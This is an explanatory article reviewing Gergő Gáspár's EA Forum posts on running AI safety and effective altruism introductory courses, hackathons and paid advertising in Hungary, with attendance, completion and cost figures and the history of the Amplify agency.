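# Gergő Gáspár's EA Forum posts on AI safety outreach and introductory courses

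## The first AI safety courses and events in Budapest, 2022 to 2023

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or goals their makers didn't intend. Gergő Gáspár, an organiser from Budapest, has worked since 2022 on bringing people into the field, which is known as field-building. Since 2023 he has written about this work on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. His early posts report how many people applied, how many came back and what went wrong.

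### How an introductory course works

Newcomers often enter the field through an introductory course, which organisers call a "fellowship". A handful of people meet with a facilitator, usually eight times, to discuss set texts.

The Budapest group took its texts from a curriculum that began in Cambridge, England. In 2020, newcomers to the AI safety discussion group there got lost, and people who already knew the subject learned little. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, offered to put the readings in order. The Cambridge organisers tried the result on ten leaders of local groups in early 2021, then opened it to the public that summer and took 168 participants. They later founded BlueDot Impact to run the course, which was then called AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Fundamentals, or AGISF. BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* describes the round of February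 to April 2023, which required about four hours a week. Participants read and met online in small groups for eight weeks, then spent four weeks on a project. More than 10,000 people have taken the organisation's courses, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us*.

The readings have changed with the field, but a current version shows roughly what the course covers. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), a syllabus from the student group MIT AI Alignment, starts with trends in AI progress. It then covers how a system can end up with the wrong goal, either because its designers rewarded the wrong thing or because it learned something other than what they rewarded. Later weeks cover how such a system could do damage, how people might oversee it or look inside it, and what governments can do. The last week is about careers.

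The Budapest courses used a format copied from student groups at Harvard and MIT, whose organisers describe it in *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups*. Participants have no homework. In each two-hour meeting, they read a text in silence, discuss it, and go on to the next. Most texts take 20 minutes or less to read. Slow readers needed about one and a half times as long as fast ones, so the organisers printed extra readings for people who finished early, and facilitators cut discussions short when necessary to leave time for the remaining texts.

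The Harvard and MIT organisers thought people understood more and argued better this way than when they read at home. Asked how far they were considering a career in AI safety, Harvard participants gave an average answer of 4.7 before the course and 7.4 after it. This is limited evidence that the course raised their interest, because about 40% of participants dropped out, about 65% answered the closing survey, and those who left or didn't answer were presumably less keen. The organisers also attributed part of the rise to selection.

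### From effective altruism groups to AI safety groups

Many AI safety groups grew out of EA groups at universities. One argument for a separate group, made in *AI safety university groups*, was that a reading group on AI alone could attract dozens of people, many of whom a general EA group would never have reached. The idea spread quickly, and by 2023 there were groups on about 20 American and European campuses, according to the Anchorage Daily News article *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse*. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, funded many of the student leaders. A later survey of organisers, *AI Safety University Organizing*, puts the number of groups worldwide at about 70. There is still room for more, since Chin and Rodskog's *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (2026) found groups at only 37 of the top 100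 universities in the United States.

Gáspár followed the same route. His academic background is in psychology, and he says on the Forum, where he posts as gergo, that he started with volunteer EA meetups in 2019. In 2021 he began full-time paid work with EA ELTE, a group at his university, which grew into EA Budapest and then EA Hungary. The AI safety group split off in 2022. He later became a part-time director of the European Network for AI Safety and co-founded Amplify, a marketing agency for field-building organisations. In February 2026 EA UK, which supports the movement across Britain, announced him as its new director.

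Gáspár came to EA through the philosopher Peter Singer's work on poverty. For a long time he thought AI risk was important but didn't see what he could contribute. Talking to other organisers at a retreat in summer 2022 changed his mind. Afterwards he read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on machines more intelligent than people, which motivated him further.

### The courses, round by round

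That autumn about ten people from the local EA community took the technical course in two groups. Gáspár facilitated while going through the material for the first time. He wrote that he would not have been comfortable doing that with students who had never heard of AI safety, but he already knew these people, and some knew more about the subject than he did.

Budapest AI Safety officially launched in February 2023. It opened with an intensive course that covered the first half of the curriculum in daily sessions during the week before term. Twenty-two people applied, split about evenly between a technical and a policy track. The feedback was overwhelmingly positive, but the week was stressful because the organisers had little experience, the Harvard group's guide for facilitators was not yet available, and the mentors had to prepare each session in a hurry. There were also "internal troubles",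 which Gáspár does not explain. He postponed the second half and told participants they could join the ordinary weekly course when it reached week 5.

Most of them didn't. Gáspár was somewhat reassured that most of those who had taken the first half seriously were still in the group's network. But staying in a network takes very little effort, and he gave no figure for how many had stayed.

The weekly course drew only 13 applicants. The intensive week may have already used up the interested students, since both rounds targeted the same audience, but Gáspár was not sure of this. The team also had little time for marketing that month, and the paid advertisements it relied on barely ran because Meta did not spend the budget. Since these things happened at the same time, it is unclear which of them mattered. Gáspár still thought two rounds a term were worth running, and argued for this in *You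 can run more than one fellowship per semester if you want* (2023).

In the summer round that followed, the course's eight sessions were split into two parts of four, and the second part was optional. Gáspár's report on the group's first months ends in August, so the autumn figures come from *Growing together*, a joint report by EA Hungary and AI Safety Hungary, as the Budapest group had by then renamed itself. The table counts only AI safety courses and leaves out the courses EA Hungary ran.

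| Round | Applied | Started | Finished first half | Finished course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, autumn 2022 | not given | about 10 | not given | not given |
| Intensive week, before spring term 2023 | 22 | not given | not given | most did not go on to week 5 |
| Weekly course, spring 2023 | 13 | 10 | not given | 7 |
| Split course, summer 2023 | 21 | 19 | 12 | about 10 |
| Introductory course, autumn 2023 | 38 | 26 | 18 | 16 |

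In the three rounds with full counts, 55 people started and about 33 (60%) finished. Harvard and MIT had the same completion rate, so Budapest's dropout rate seems ordinary. In the summer and autumn rounds combined, 15 people left during the first half and about four during the second. People who had done four sessions nearly always did the other four if these were offered straight away. After the intensive week, the remaining sessions were not offered straight away, and most people dropped out. The numbers are very small and the formats differed, but the pattern fits Gáspár's worry at the time that postponing would make the group lose momentum.

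He found the AI safety course somewhat easier to advertise than the EA one, and its applicants were on average more academically inclined. He thought many of them would probably never have applied to a course on effective altruism, though those who took the AI course seriously tended to be sympathetic to EA ideas too.

### Two hackathons

Gáspár hosted weekend hackathons mainly to meet students who were new to AI safety. They took much less time than a course, which could last up to two months. Teams form on Friday, work on a project and hand it in on Sunday. In November 2023 he wrote up what he had learned, noting that he had hosted these events rather than organised them. Apart Research, which ran the Alignment Jam series, found the speakers and provided mentors and money, while the local host looked after the room, the food and the participants.

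Gáspár agreed at the last minute to host the January 2023 event. About 13 people signed up, about 10 came and about 7 stayed for most of it. About 45 people signed up for a March hackathon on AI governance (the rules and institutions that could keep AI in check), and Gáspár wrote that about half of them came. His other report gives a lower count of 18 attendees and five organisers, with about 14 people seriously involved. The drop from sign-ups to attendance surprised him, and it matters to hosts because they have to order lunch and book a room. For an event starting on a Friday, he advises asking people on Wednesday to confirm by Thursday. When he asked earlier, many people confirmed and then didn't come.

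Alignment Jam had an online channel where participants could ask its organisers and mentors questions, so in theory a host needed no technical knowledge. But newcomers never used the channel. Gáspár found that most people are too shy to ask a beginner's question in front of strangers, so he suggests that the host visit each team about twice a day and ask how things are going. Even a host without much background can often answer a question, find the right reading, or help someone turn a vague confusion into a question and post it.

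Teams of mixed experience also need watching. The stronger members may not notice that the weakest one can't follow and feels left out, and sometimes one person takes over the discussion. Gáspár's sign-up form asks people what sort of team they want. Beginners who asked to work with experienced people expect to learn from them, but those who end up with them by accident mostly find out how little they know.

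Gáspár did not expect much from the projects. He thinks it is fine if participants' first attempt is naive, because what matters is that a few of the most engaged people hear about AI safety for the first time and go deeper afterwards. He gives only two examples as evidence, both from the March event. He later hired someone who discovered AI safety there, and another person there put him in touch with a youth organisation, which led among other things to a small speaking slot at Brain Bar, a festival about the future. He did not say how many attendees went on to take the course, and he warned other hosts not to expect attendees to do so by default, because people are busy.

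Gáspár admitted that he had not done "an amazing job" of contacting promising people after the events. Next time he planned to email everyone within a day or two, interview first-time attendees and direct people to the newsletter. If a hackathon's value lies in what a few people do in the following months, the group had been neglecting the most important part. Follow-up was still a problem in 2024. EA Hungary and AI Safety Hungary acknowledged in their report for that year that they had not consistently given promising members career support, partly for lack of time.

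### Strain, socials and a late-planned retreat

In February and March 2023, a new and mostly inexperienced team ran an intensive course, a retreat and a hackathon, and started a weekly course. Gáspár wrote that he had wanted to grow the group quickly, partly out of worry about AI and partly out of perfectionism. He set "overly ambitious goals that will strain yourself and your team", and thought this had probably reduced what the group would achieve in the long run.

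The retreat, held for about 20 people at the end of February, was organized hastily, though participants found it useful. Gáspár left choosing mentors to the last minute and assumed that an AI safety retreat needed at least one person with technical research experience. Someone from Apart Research was willing to fly in. Instead, the mentors were three local people who had been studying AI safety for six to twelve months. They could answer all the attendees' questions, since most attendees had barely finished the introductory course, and Gáspár was glad that the person from Apart Research hadn't flown in. He has since become less enthusiastic about retreats. In December 2025, under the username gergo, he published a post against most community retreats, and he has argued in Forum comments that one-day local events are more cost-effective because nobody has to pay for travel or accommodation.

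Gáspár changed his mind about socials sooner. He held them every week or two that summer, and 5 to 15 people came. He concluded that they were pleasant but not worth much staff time, and that volunteers should run most of them. He kept one social for each introductory course and a simple monthly meetup, so that people had something to attend between courses. After December 2023 the group paused the monthly meetup too, because so few people came.

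Other organisers disagree. Everyone who voted in the poll behind *AI Safety University Organizing* wanted socials every one or two weeks, given enough capacity. This may be because they ran university groups, whose members already share a campus, while Gáspár was spending paid hours bringing people together from across a city. Neither he nor they measured what the socials led to.

### Leading the group without a technical degree

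Gáspár, a psychologist, also describes "a lot of impostor syndrome" about starting an AI safety group with no background in science or engineering. He came to think this was mostly unjustified, because AI governance, which needs other skills, was becoming a larger part of the field, and because he could hire people part-time to lead the technical and policy courses while he worked on operations and strategy. He granted that a science or engineering background would have made some things easier.

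That answer depends heavily on the hiring. By autumn 2023 the group was paying Gáspár, a technical lead, a policy lead and an operations lead, all part-time, and by the end of the year their paid hours came to about 70 a week in total. EA Funds covered the salaries and Open Philanthropy covered the running costs. One of Open Philanthropy's grants, listed in its *AI Safety Hungary*, was for $22,450. Few AI safety groups have 70 paid hours a week. A founder without a budget can learn more from the 2022 pilot, in which Gáspár started a course among people who knew as much as he did or more.

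### What the report leaves out

Gáspár says that courses and events are only a means of getting more talented and thoughtful people to work on AI safety. He reports little about that outcome. One member got into SERI MATS, a research training programme, another got into AI Safety Camp, and "a couple of people" changed their careers significantly. He keeps private notes on whom the group helped and how much difference it made, but he did not want to publish them even with the names removed, because the information is sensitive and involves a lot of guesswork.

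That reason is fair, but it leaves outside readers with only attendance figures. The closest thing to a published estimate of the group's effect is for the EAGxWarsaw conference. About 28 people went from Hungary, and Gáspár guessed that about 24 of them would not have gone otherwise. That figure combines the effects of EA Hungary and the AI safety group, and he credited eight or nine to the AI safety group.

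The report on the group's first months received one comment, an automatically generated summary from the Forum's staff. Gáspár ended the hackathon post by asking readers for disagreements, further tips and questions, but nobody on the Forum replied. The copy on LessWrong, a related discussion site where he posts as gergogaspar, got three points and no comments.

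## Shorter and split courses, 2023 to 2025

An eight-week course is a big commitment for someone who has barely heard of AI safety and doesn't yet know whether they'll like the readings or the people. By December 2023, Gáspár had written several posts about making that first commitment smaller. They are part of *Experiments in Local Community Building*, a series about what EA Hungary and AI Safety Hungary tried in their second year, written mostly for organisers of other local groups. Three of his proposals build on each other. He says organisers should advertise only the first four sessions and let people opt in to the other four. They can hold those first four sessions within one week. They can also run a weekly group and a one-week group in the same term, then merge them for sessions five to eight.

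### The Dutch course behind the idea

In October 2021 Positive Impact Society Erasmus, the EA group at Erasmus University Rotterdam, launched its own four-week introductory course and made it compulsory for new members. Participants prepared for 90 minutes each week and met for another 90. Forty-nine students took part and only three dropped out. Thirty-two then joined the group, 17 of them as active organisers.

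The year before, 32 people had taken an optional eight-week course and nine had dropped out. That comparison may exaggerate the short course's advantage, because another organisation ran the earlier one online, while the new one met in person, let participants get to know the Rotterdam group, and was required for membership. Members' own answers are better evidence, as only about one in five of those an organiser asked said they would have joined an eight-week course.

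Members also told the organisers that they would have liked to continue after four weeks. They suggested advertising four weeks and then offering four more, which is how Gáspár later ran his split course. He credits the Rotterdam group's account with getting him to think about it. But Rotterdam had condensed the main EA topics into four weeks, while Budapest split BlueDot's AI safety curriculum in half, so someone who left the Budapest course after session four had seen only half the subject. With a syllabus like MIT's, which covers careers in the last week, they would have missed that week.

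### Running a split course

Much of Gáspár's advice is about the moment when participants decide whether to stay. He suggests mentioning on the website from the start that motivated people can attend further sessions. Facilitators should then bring this up in week two or three, so that people have time to think about it. At the beginning of session four, everyone fills in a form on which they can sign up for the second half, subscribe to the newsletter or ask to join the group's chats. This lets the organisers at least stay in touch with people who are about to leave.

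Some of his team's facilitators didn't know that the format had changed, and confused people who had signed up for four sessions by talking about later ones. Others mentioned the second half too late for anyone to plan around it. Gáspár also found that people who hear that the second half is optional may assume that each session in it is optional too, and come only for the topics they like. He advises telling them that they can decline the second half, but that if they join they should come to all four sessions.

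Facilitators also fill in a short form after every session that includes attendance, because otherwise the coordinator soon forgets who has done the whole course and who has done half. If someone who has done only half applies to a more advanced course, Gáspár would still let them in, but would have them read the missing material and ideally discuss each topic with someone for half an hour. For four topics, that is two hours of individual teaching per person, which is a lot for a group run by a few part-time staff.

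### Four sessions in one week

Gáspár first tried the one-week version in August 2022, with an EA course that met from Monday to Thursday and had a social on Friday. He now recommends taking Wednesday off and holding the last session on Friday. Someone who misses a session of a daily course has only a day to catch up, rather than the week a weekly course allows, and may be several readings behind by Thursday.

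The first four sessions of the EA course come with about 300 pages of required reading, which is hard to get through at home between daily meetings. The AI safety course is easier to compress because groups already do most of the reading during meetings.

Gáspár also tried in-session reading for the EA course, with about 40 people over two rounds. Reading took up about half of each meeting, so participants covered much less material. Groups that read in the session wanted more discussion and wished they could read at home, while groups that read at home often arrived unprepared and wished they could read in the session. He came to prefer home reading for EA courses and in-session reading for technical ones, since people understand technical texts better if they can discuss them immediately.

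The one-week format is for students, who may have a nearly empty week before term or during a break. People with jobs, whether participants or volunteer facilitators, can usually find two hours a week for a month much more easily than eight hours in one week. Gáspár had also wanted to try the format during the autumn or spring break, but the Hungarian government kept cancelling the breaks, citing energy shortages.

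Other organisers have compressed their courses too. BlueDot Impact has offered a five-day online course, which Li-Lian Ang advertised on LessWrong at three hours a day. That is 15 hours in total, compared with eight for four two-hour sessions. EA Finland ran a weekend course for 20 people in three cities in spring 2025, and found it more accessible than its usual five-week programme.

### Who stayed for the second half

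Of 82 people who finished the first four sessions, 51 (62%) finished the other four. Gáspár didn't separate EA courses from AI safety courses in this figure, and he warned that the data were not of high quality. The rate ranged from 30% for a one-week course to 83% for a weekly one. The weekly course may be the summer 2023 AI safety course, where about 10 of 12 people went on.

One-week courses seem to lose more people at the halfway point than weekly courses. Gáspár's *Community building from scratch* reports that 23 people finished the four days of the August 2022 trial, and that 13 signed up for the rest and completed it. The AI safety week of February 2023 lost most of its participants after the first half. Gáspár expected 65–85% of people to continue in future weekly courses, and 40–70% in courses that began with an intensive week.

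In 2022 he had hoped that participants who were too busy for the second half would finish it in a later round. A few did, but he had the impression that most never came back, including people who had seemed quite excited. He attributes this to the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long things will take. They think they are very busy now and will have time next semester, but then they are even busier. So he recommends starting the second half straight away where possible, and personally contacting anyone especially promising who leaves.

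Against these losses, Gáspár guesses that advertising four sessions instead of eight brings in 10–20% more applicants, though he says this would be hard to measure reliably. He cites the groups in Rotterdam and Utrecht as well as his own experience. The Utrecht evidence is thin, because it comes from a facilitator who thought the shorter course had probably led to more sign-ups and proposed adding a question to the feedback form to find out.

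Gáspár doesn't calculate whether the gain makes up for the loss, so this example is not his. Suppose 100 people start an ordinary eight-week course and 60 finish, which was the completion rate at Harvard and MIT. If splitting the course brings in 15% more starters, 115 people start. At least 60 of them will finish all eight sessions as long as the completion rate stays above about 52%, a relative drop of about 13%.

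The completion rate for the Hungarian AI safety courses was close to that line. In the four split rounds between summer 2023 and autumn 2024 for which the organisers counted how many people started, about 107 people started and about 57 (53%) finished everything. This is a rough comparison, since nobody knows how many would have finished an unsplit course in Hungary, and Gáspár's guess was about applicants, many of whom never start. Splitting probably increased the number of people who completed half the course, but these figures give little reason to think that many more completed all of it.

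Gáspár thinks most of a group's impact may come from a few members who become very committed, and that this is a reason to make the course accessible and see who turns up. But he concedes that those people might have signed up for eight weeks anyway: "I really don't know!" That seems to me an important question to leave open, because his argument for making the course accessible depends on it.

 The question proposed in Utrecht, put to every applicant, would have been a cheap way to get a rough answer.

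### What each format cost to fill

Gáspár also compared the cost of finding participants for one-week and four-week courses, again without separating EA from AI safety. He counted "standout attendees" but didn't define the term.

| | One-week courses | Four-week courses |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $565.27 | $471.43 |
| Applicants | 25 | 18 |
| Standout attendees | 8 | 6 |
| Cost per applicant | $22.61 | $26.19 |
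| Cost per standout attendee | $70.66 | $78.57 |

The one-week courses look slightly cheaper per applicant and per standout attendee, but the numbers are too small to support a ranking. With one fewer standout attendee, the one-week courses would have cost $80.75 per standout attendee, more than the four-week courses. With three more applicants, the four-week courses would have been cheaper per applicant. The share of applicants who stood out was nearly the same, at 32% and 33%, so there is no sign that either format attracted better people. Gáspár said that he was "eyeballing" the results and wouldn't put much weight on them.

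The comparison also doesn't cover the second half. If fewer people continue after an intensive week, the cost per graduate could easily be higher even when the cost per applicant is lower.

### Do people need the extra weeks?

Complaints about the eight-week course predate Gáspár's series. Ashley Lin's *We need alternatives to Intro EA Fellowships* (2021) mainly objects that the format is too slow for people who are excited early on. Lin, who helped run the EA group at the University of Pennsylvania, had seen participants finish a discussion excited, go back to their coursework, and lose that excitement by the next week's meeting. Busy people were also reluctant to commit eight weeks to something they had never tried. By Lin's count, the course took about 24 hours of a participant's time, so a group could fit the readings into a three-day retreat, or use a three-week sprint to find the most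 promising people.

Several readers doubted this. One, Mauricio, argued that people understand and remember ideas better when they spend more time on them, and that books change people's worldviews more often than talks or articles do. Ideas such as giving weight to animals or the far future are hard to absorb from a quick summary. An organiser at the University of Chicago said that life after university is also hectic, so turning up week after week is a useful sign of who will stay involved.

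Gáspár accepts that people may need time to absorb unfamiliar ideas, particularly if organisers want them to act on those ideas later. He isn't sure whether this outweighs the benefits of a one-week course, and says only that the format deserves more experiments. One benefit is that organisers learn within days who is excited and can support them sooner. The optional second half, which he would always run weekly, restores some of that time for people who stay.

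Gáspár worries more specifically about people who do half a course and stay in the group. They may lower the level of discussion at meetups, or apply to an EA conference and either get rejected and lose heart or get in without really understanding what EA is. He minds the last possibility less, because a conference can show a talented newcomer that the movement is more than a few students reading philosophy. He mentions two students who took the first half of the AI safety course but couldn't commit to the rest. They got into an EA conference in Poland, which motivated them to learn about EA, and they started a group at their own university. He admits that this experience might influence him too much.

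Participants told the organisers that they were pretty tired by the end of the intensive week. In-session reading and a free Wednesday help participants, but the coordinator should still expect to be busy all week and needs to book facilitators well in advance. Gáspár points out that the week is much cheaper than a retreat.

Lin's post ended by asking whether anyone had tried such alternatives. It received 171 points and 60 comments, according to the Forum's topic page *Introductory fellowship*. Gáspár's account of running a one-week course got 17 points and no comments. His post on split courses also drew no comments, and the one on merged groups drew only an automatic summary. One reader responded to the post on courses without homework, asking how many people the lessons were based on. Gáspár replied that he should have included the number. About 45 people had taken the one-week EA course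 in two rounds, and about 20 had taken the AI safety version in one.

### Merging a weekly and a one-week group

The third proposal is meant to close the gap after the intensive week. A weekly group starts at the beginning of term. When it reaches the middle of the course, during the autumn or spring break, a new group does the first four sessions in a few days. Both groups then take sessions five to eight together. People who missed the start of term get another chance to join, and nobody has to wait for a later round to finish the course.

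The main difficulty is timing, because every weekly group has to finish session four before the break. Gáspár recommends the schedule mainly to teams that have run several weekly courses or have someone experienced in operations. He also tells organisers to consider what else they could do with the time, since running a second round leaves less of the year for other work, even if it takes less work per participant. He gives some weight to the argument that a course should feel special and happen perhaps twice a year, but it doesn't change his mind.

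When gergo published this plan in December 2023, he had never run it. His teams had only held an intensive week before term and then a separate weekly course. In May 2024 he added that they had merged a weekly group with one that started during spring break, and that it "went relatively well", but he gave no figures. That spring, 30 people finished the first half of the AI safety course and 17 (57%) finished the second. If these figures are from the merged round, merging did not obviously stop people from leaving halfway.

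### The courses in 2024

That count comes from EA Hungary and AI Safety Hungary, which published their 2024 results in 2025. All these courses had an optional second half. The EA courses were weekly, while the AI safety courses included both weekly and one-week groups.

| Introductory course | Applied | Started | Finished first half | Finished all eight sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, spring 2024 | 72 | 32 | 30 | 17 |
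| AI safety, summer 2024 | 132 | no data | 36 | 22 |
| AI safety, autumn 2024 | 136 | 30 | 29 | 14 |
| EA, spring 2024 | 67 | no data | 23 | 13 |
| EA, summer 2024 | 47 | no data | 12 | 4 |
| EA, autumn 2024 | 101 | 30 | 18 | 11 |

Including autumn 2023, 113 people finished the first half of the AI safety course, and 69 of them (61%) finished all of it. In the EA course, 68 people finished the first half and 33 of them (49%) finished all of it. Gáspár had expected 65–85% of people to continue in weekly courses, but the four EA rounds had rates between 33% and 61%.

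The AI safety figures also show that more applicants do not always lead to more graduates. In autumn 2023, 38 people applied and 16 finished. A year later, after the group advertised much more widely, 136 applied and 14 finished. Nearly everyone who started in autumn 2024 completed the first four sessions, so the big losses came before the course began and again at the halfway point. Gáspár hoped that splitting the course would raise applications by 10–20%, but a rise of that size matters little when fewer than a quarter of applicants start.

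In early 2024 the AI safety group expanded from Budapest to the whole country. From that spring both groups taught all their courses online, which saved the cost and trouble of booking rooms and let in students from university towns such as Debrecen, Pécs and Szeged. Most new members still came from Budapest. The organisers thought that people who met online probably felt less part of a community, but accepted this because of the time and money saved.

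They saw no significant drop in commitment after the move online, but the completion figures are mixed. In the AI safety course, the share of participants continuing past session four fell from 89% in the last round before the move to 56% across the three online rounds, while in the EA course it rose from 33% to 53%.

AI Safety Hungary also ran a more advanced technical course in spring 2024, based on BlueDot's Alignment 201. Fourteen people started and ten finished. They found it valuable but somewhat outdated and too theoretical.

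For the introductory course, the group considered replacing BlueDot's curriculum with *AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, a textbook and course from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It decided against this and gave no reasons. AISIG, a student group in the Dutch city of Groningen, announced in *Courses* that it would switch to the new course for 2024–25, after teaching the older curriculum to more than 40 students. It chose the new course for its broader scope, which includes malicious use, accidents during development and the danger of people depending too much on AI, as well as the control of AI systems.

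AI Safety Hungary also began running courses with groups abroad. In summer 2024 it ran its course in parallel with AI Safety Dublin, whose *Introductory Courses in AI Safety* advertised all eight weeks at once. For 2025 it planned to join AI Safety Collab, which handles applications and scheduling for many local groups. ENAIS, Lili and Dennis (2025) offered an orientation week and four weeks of discussion in *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter*, their call for that winter's round. AI Safety Collab reported a 54% completion rate for its recent cohorts, about the same as the share of starters in Hungary who finished all eight sessions.

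## Paid advertising for courses, 2023 to 2026

Some organisers doubted that ads would attract anyone they wanted on a course. In *gergo's Quick takes* (gergo, 2023), Gáspár attributed this to a vague intuition that people who click on ads "are not smart or cool". He used to share this intuition, but many of the people who joined his groups through ads turned out to be talented, motivated and open-minded. Sanjay, a reader, was surprised that anyone objected, since larger EA organisations already advertised. Gáspár acknowledged that he had talked to only a handful of people, and specifically about introductory courses.

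Gáspár looked at five campaigns for EA and AI safety courses, which cost $1,019 in total. They brought in 34 applicants at about $30 each, counting people who signed up but never came. About 15 of the 34 got involved with the group and seemed promising to him, at about $68 each. By "promising" he meant new members he was excited to have and happy to support, and he acknowledged that such judgements are prone to bias.

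Across campaigns, the cost per applicant ranged from $12 to $47, and the cost per highly motivated applicant from $20 to $142. Gáspár didn't yet know why the costs varied so much. Some of the variation may be chance, because the average campaign cost about $200 and brought in only three highly motivated applicants. One fewer would have raised the cost of each from $68 to $102.

### What an applicant cost

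By January 2024, Gáspár had spent about $1,260 over a year and a half on Facebook and Instagram ads for both kinds of course. The ads brought in 53 applicants, at a cost of $23.80 each. At least four of them had brought a friend, and counting those friends gives 57 applicants at $22.10 each.

Gáspár called all of these applicants "additional", meaning that they would not have applied without the ads. He had no round without ads for comparison, so this is an assumption, and some of them might have seen a poster or heard about the course from a friend anyway. The assumption is most plausible for the international students, whom he had no other good way to reach. Many of them came from poorer countries and were in Hungary on scholarships, and their universities did little to help them settle in. Gáspár found them more ambitious than the average student.

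Gáspár estimated that 20–35% of applicants never started the course, though he hadn't kept good track of this. By that estimate, each person who started cost about $28–37. He thought about 30% of applicants took the course very seriously, which would be 16 or 17 people at $74–79 each. This is close to the previous August's figure of $68, but the two estimates are hardly independent, since he was judging many of the same participants both times.

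The figures cover only what Meta charged, not the hours staff spent making the ads and running the courses, and they don't track anyone's later career. Gáspár thought the ads did well partly because the courses had only four sessions, sometimes held within a single week. He planned to spend more, and wrote that the ads would still look pretty good even if he was overestimating their cost-effectiveness tenfold. An overestimate that large would put the cost above $220 per applicant.

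One reader asked how many of the extra applicants were strong candidates. Another, who worked in marketing, asked how Gáspár had made the ads. He had shown them to people aged about 18 to 26 within roughly 40 kilometres of Budapest and narrowed the audience by interests, many of which came from a Czech organiser who had interviewed EA members about what they followed on Facebook. A friendly group photo seemed to get more clicks per dollar than a poster, but he didn't know whether it brought more motivated applicants. He had not compared different messages, and had used only one picture per campaign. He now considered using one picture a mistake, because Meta's software can try several and soon favours the ones that do best.

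### The 5% assumption

Gáspár wrote in August 2023 that ads would be worth it even if only 5% of these people ended up in a high-impact job. If he meant the 15 promising ones, the $1,019 spent on advertising would come to about $1,360 for each person who gets such a job ($1,019 / (15 × 0.05)).

The 5% figure is an assumption, and five campaigns were far too few to test it. If each of 15 people has a 5% chance, there is a 46% chance that none of them succeeds. Including staff time would also raise the cost considerably. Amplify, the agency he later co-founded, put its own labour and overhead at about $1,000 per client. If each of the five campaigns had needed that much, the cost per person would have been about $8,000.

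Even that is small compared with the benefit Amplify later claimed for such a person. Its team cited a survey in which EA organisations valued a new community member as capable as a typical junior hire at about $2 million on average. Anyone who accepts a figure like that could underestimate the price of ads by a factor of a hundred and still want to buy them. The argument therefore depends much less on the price of ads than on whether people who come through them get these jobs, and whether they would have got them anyway.

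There is a little evidence on Gáspár's guess that 5% of promising participants end up in high-impact jobs. EA Hungary and AI Safety Hungary counted 45 participants between autumn 2023 and the end of 2024 who came through ads and whom facilitators later labelled promising, 22 in EA courses and 23 in AI safety courses. At that rate, about two of them would end up in high-impact jobs. Amplify's team named three people from the early Hungarian campaigns who had found relevant work. One discovered AI safety at a hackathon, received a career grant from Open Philanthropy and then did contract work for two organisations, including the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The other two became paid staff at AI Safety Hungary. This roughly matches Gáspár's guess, but the three are selected successes, and two of them went to work for the group that had placed the ads.

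### Amplify

In September 2024 Gáspár and Milán Alexy, who by then ran EA Hungary, launched Amplify to do the same for other groups. Two agencies already did marketing for EA organisations, but neither supported local groups. Amplify's help was free at first. Organisers filled in two short forms, then reviewed the campaign with Amplify on a call of 20 to 30 minutes and launched it together at the end.

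Amplify had supported about 40 organisations by January 2025. In November its team still put the number at "more than 40", so either it took on few new clients that year or one of the counts was imprecise. By then the agency was short of money, and *Runway till January* (2025), its funding appeal, warned that it might have to pause or shut down the following January.

The main result in the appeal was more than 3,000 expressions of interest in EA and AI safety programmes. An expression of interest meant that someone had left a name and email address and asked for more information. The team guessed that at least 10% of them would take part in a course, which would be 300 people, but it didn't have enough data to give a typical cost per participant. It gave these examples instead, with labour and overhead included:

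| Campaign | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| EA Netherlands, introductory course | 3 participants, 2 of whom pledged to give part of their income to charity | about $570 per pledge |
| MARS, a research fellowship in Cambridge, England | 1 successful applicant from outside the organisers' network | about $1,700 |
| EA South Africa Summit | 7 attendees, 3 of whom later volunteered | about $159 per attendee |
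| Centre for Reducing Suffering, e-book | 464 newsletter sign-ups and downloads | about $4.39 each |

Only MARS, which the Cambridge AI Safety Hub runs, is an AI safety programme, and its advertising brought in one person. The Dutch figure of about $380 per participant is roughly ten times the Hungarian one, mostly because it includes Amplify's time. That makes it a better guide to what a group would actually pay.

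The team told donors that $1,000 would support one organisation, or two if clients paid half of Amplify's costs, as the team normally asked. Clients also paid for the ads, on which the team recommended spending $500–1,000. The team put the total at roughly $1,000 per organisation, but its figures add up to $1,500–2,000, with $500 from the donor, $500 from the client and $500–1,000 for ads.

### Why funders said no

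Amplify had started with grants from Open Philanthropy and the EA Infrastructure Fund, but neither renewed its support. The Infrastructure Fund explained that it was not convinced Amplify was better for organisations than an ordinary agency, expected much of the demand to come from less valuable projects, and did not find the cost per attendee competitive.

On the first point, Amplify replied that it charged $50 an hour, while commercial agencies charged $150–250, and that it already understood the field. Adam Jones, who had worked at BlueDot Impact, supported this in the comments. He said BlueDot had used many outside agencies and lost a lot of time explaining things to them, while work with people who understood AI safety went much faster.

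The team partly accepted the second objection. It said it should have been more selective about which groups got subsidised help, since many were volunteer-run and could not easily show what their participants went on to do. It planned to favour groups that already had funding, and acknowledged that this would exclude more small groups, especially in poorer countries.

David Moss, who works on surveys at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, described a dilemma his team had faced. Funders often don't want to pay for services to small groups, because most of these groups don't meet their bar for funding. But if a service is for large organisations, funders say the organisations should pay for it themselves. Gáspár answered that a few small groups, including his own in Hungary, had been getting grants for years, and that he hoped clients would budget for marketing once they had seen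 it work. EA Netherlands had done so, hiring Amplify for a conference after a free first campaign.

The team also considered whether the true cost of a career change was much higher, since someone has to teach and advise the people the ads bring in. It replied that client groups already had courses and mentors, and mainly lacked enough qualified participants. That doesn't fit Gáspár's own groups very well, since by autumn 2024 AI Safety Hungary had nearly ten times as many applicants as graduates, and too little time to advise the promising ones.

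The appeal drew only two donations, of $500 and $20, on Manifund, a site for funding projects. In an update on 30 December 2025, the team said that Amplify had signed larger contracts soon after publishing the appeal and was no longer at risk of closing. Without outside funding, however, it could not take on free or subsidised work for the small groups it had set out to help. It hoped to resume this work once it had built up reserves. Gáspár left at the end of 2025 to run EA UK, though he planned to keep advising Paul Dodd, his co-director. By September 2026, Gáspár's Forum profile listed Amplify among his past roles.

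### Short posts as a way into longer reading

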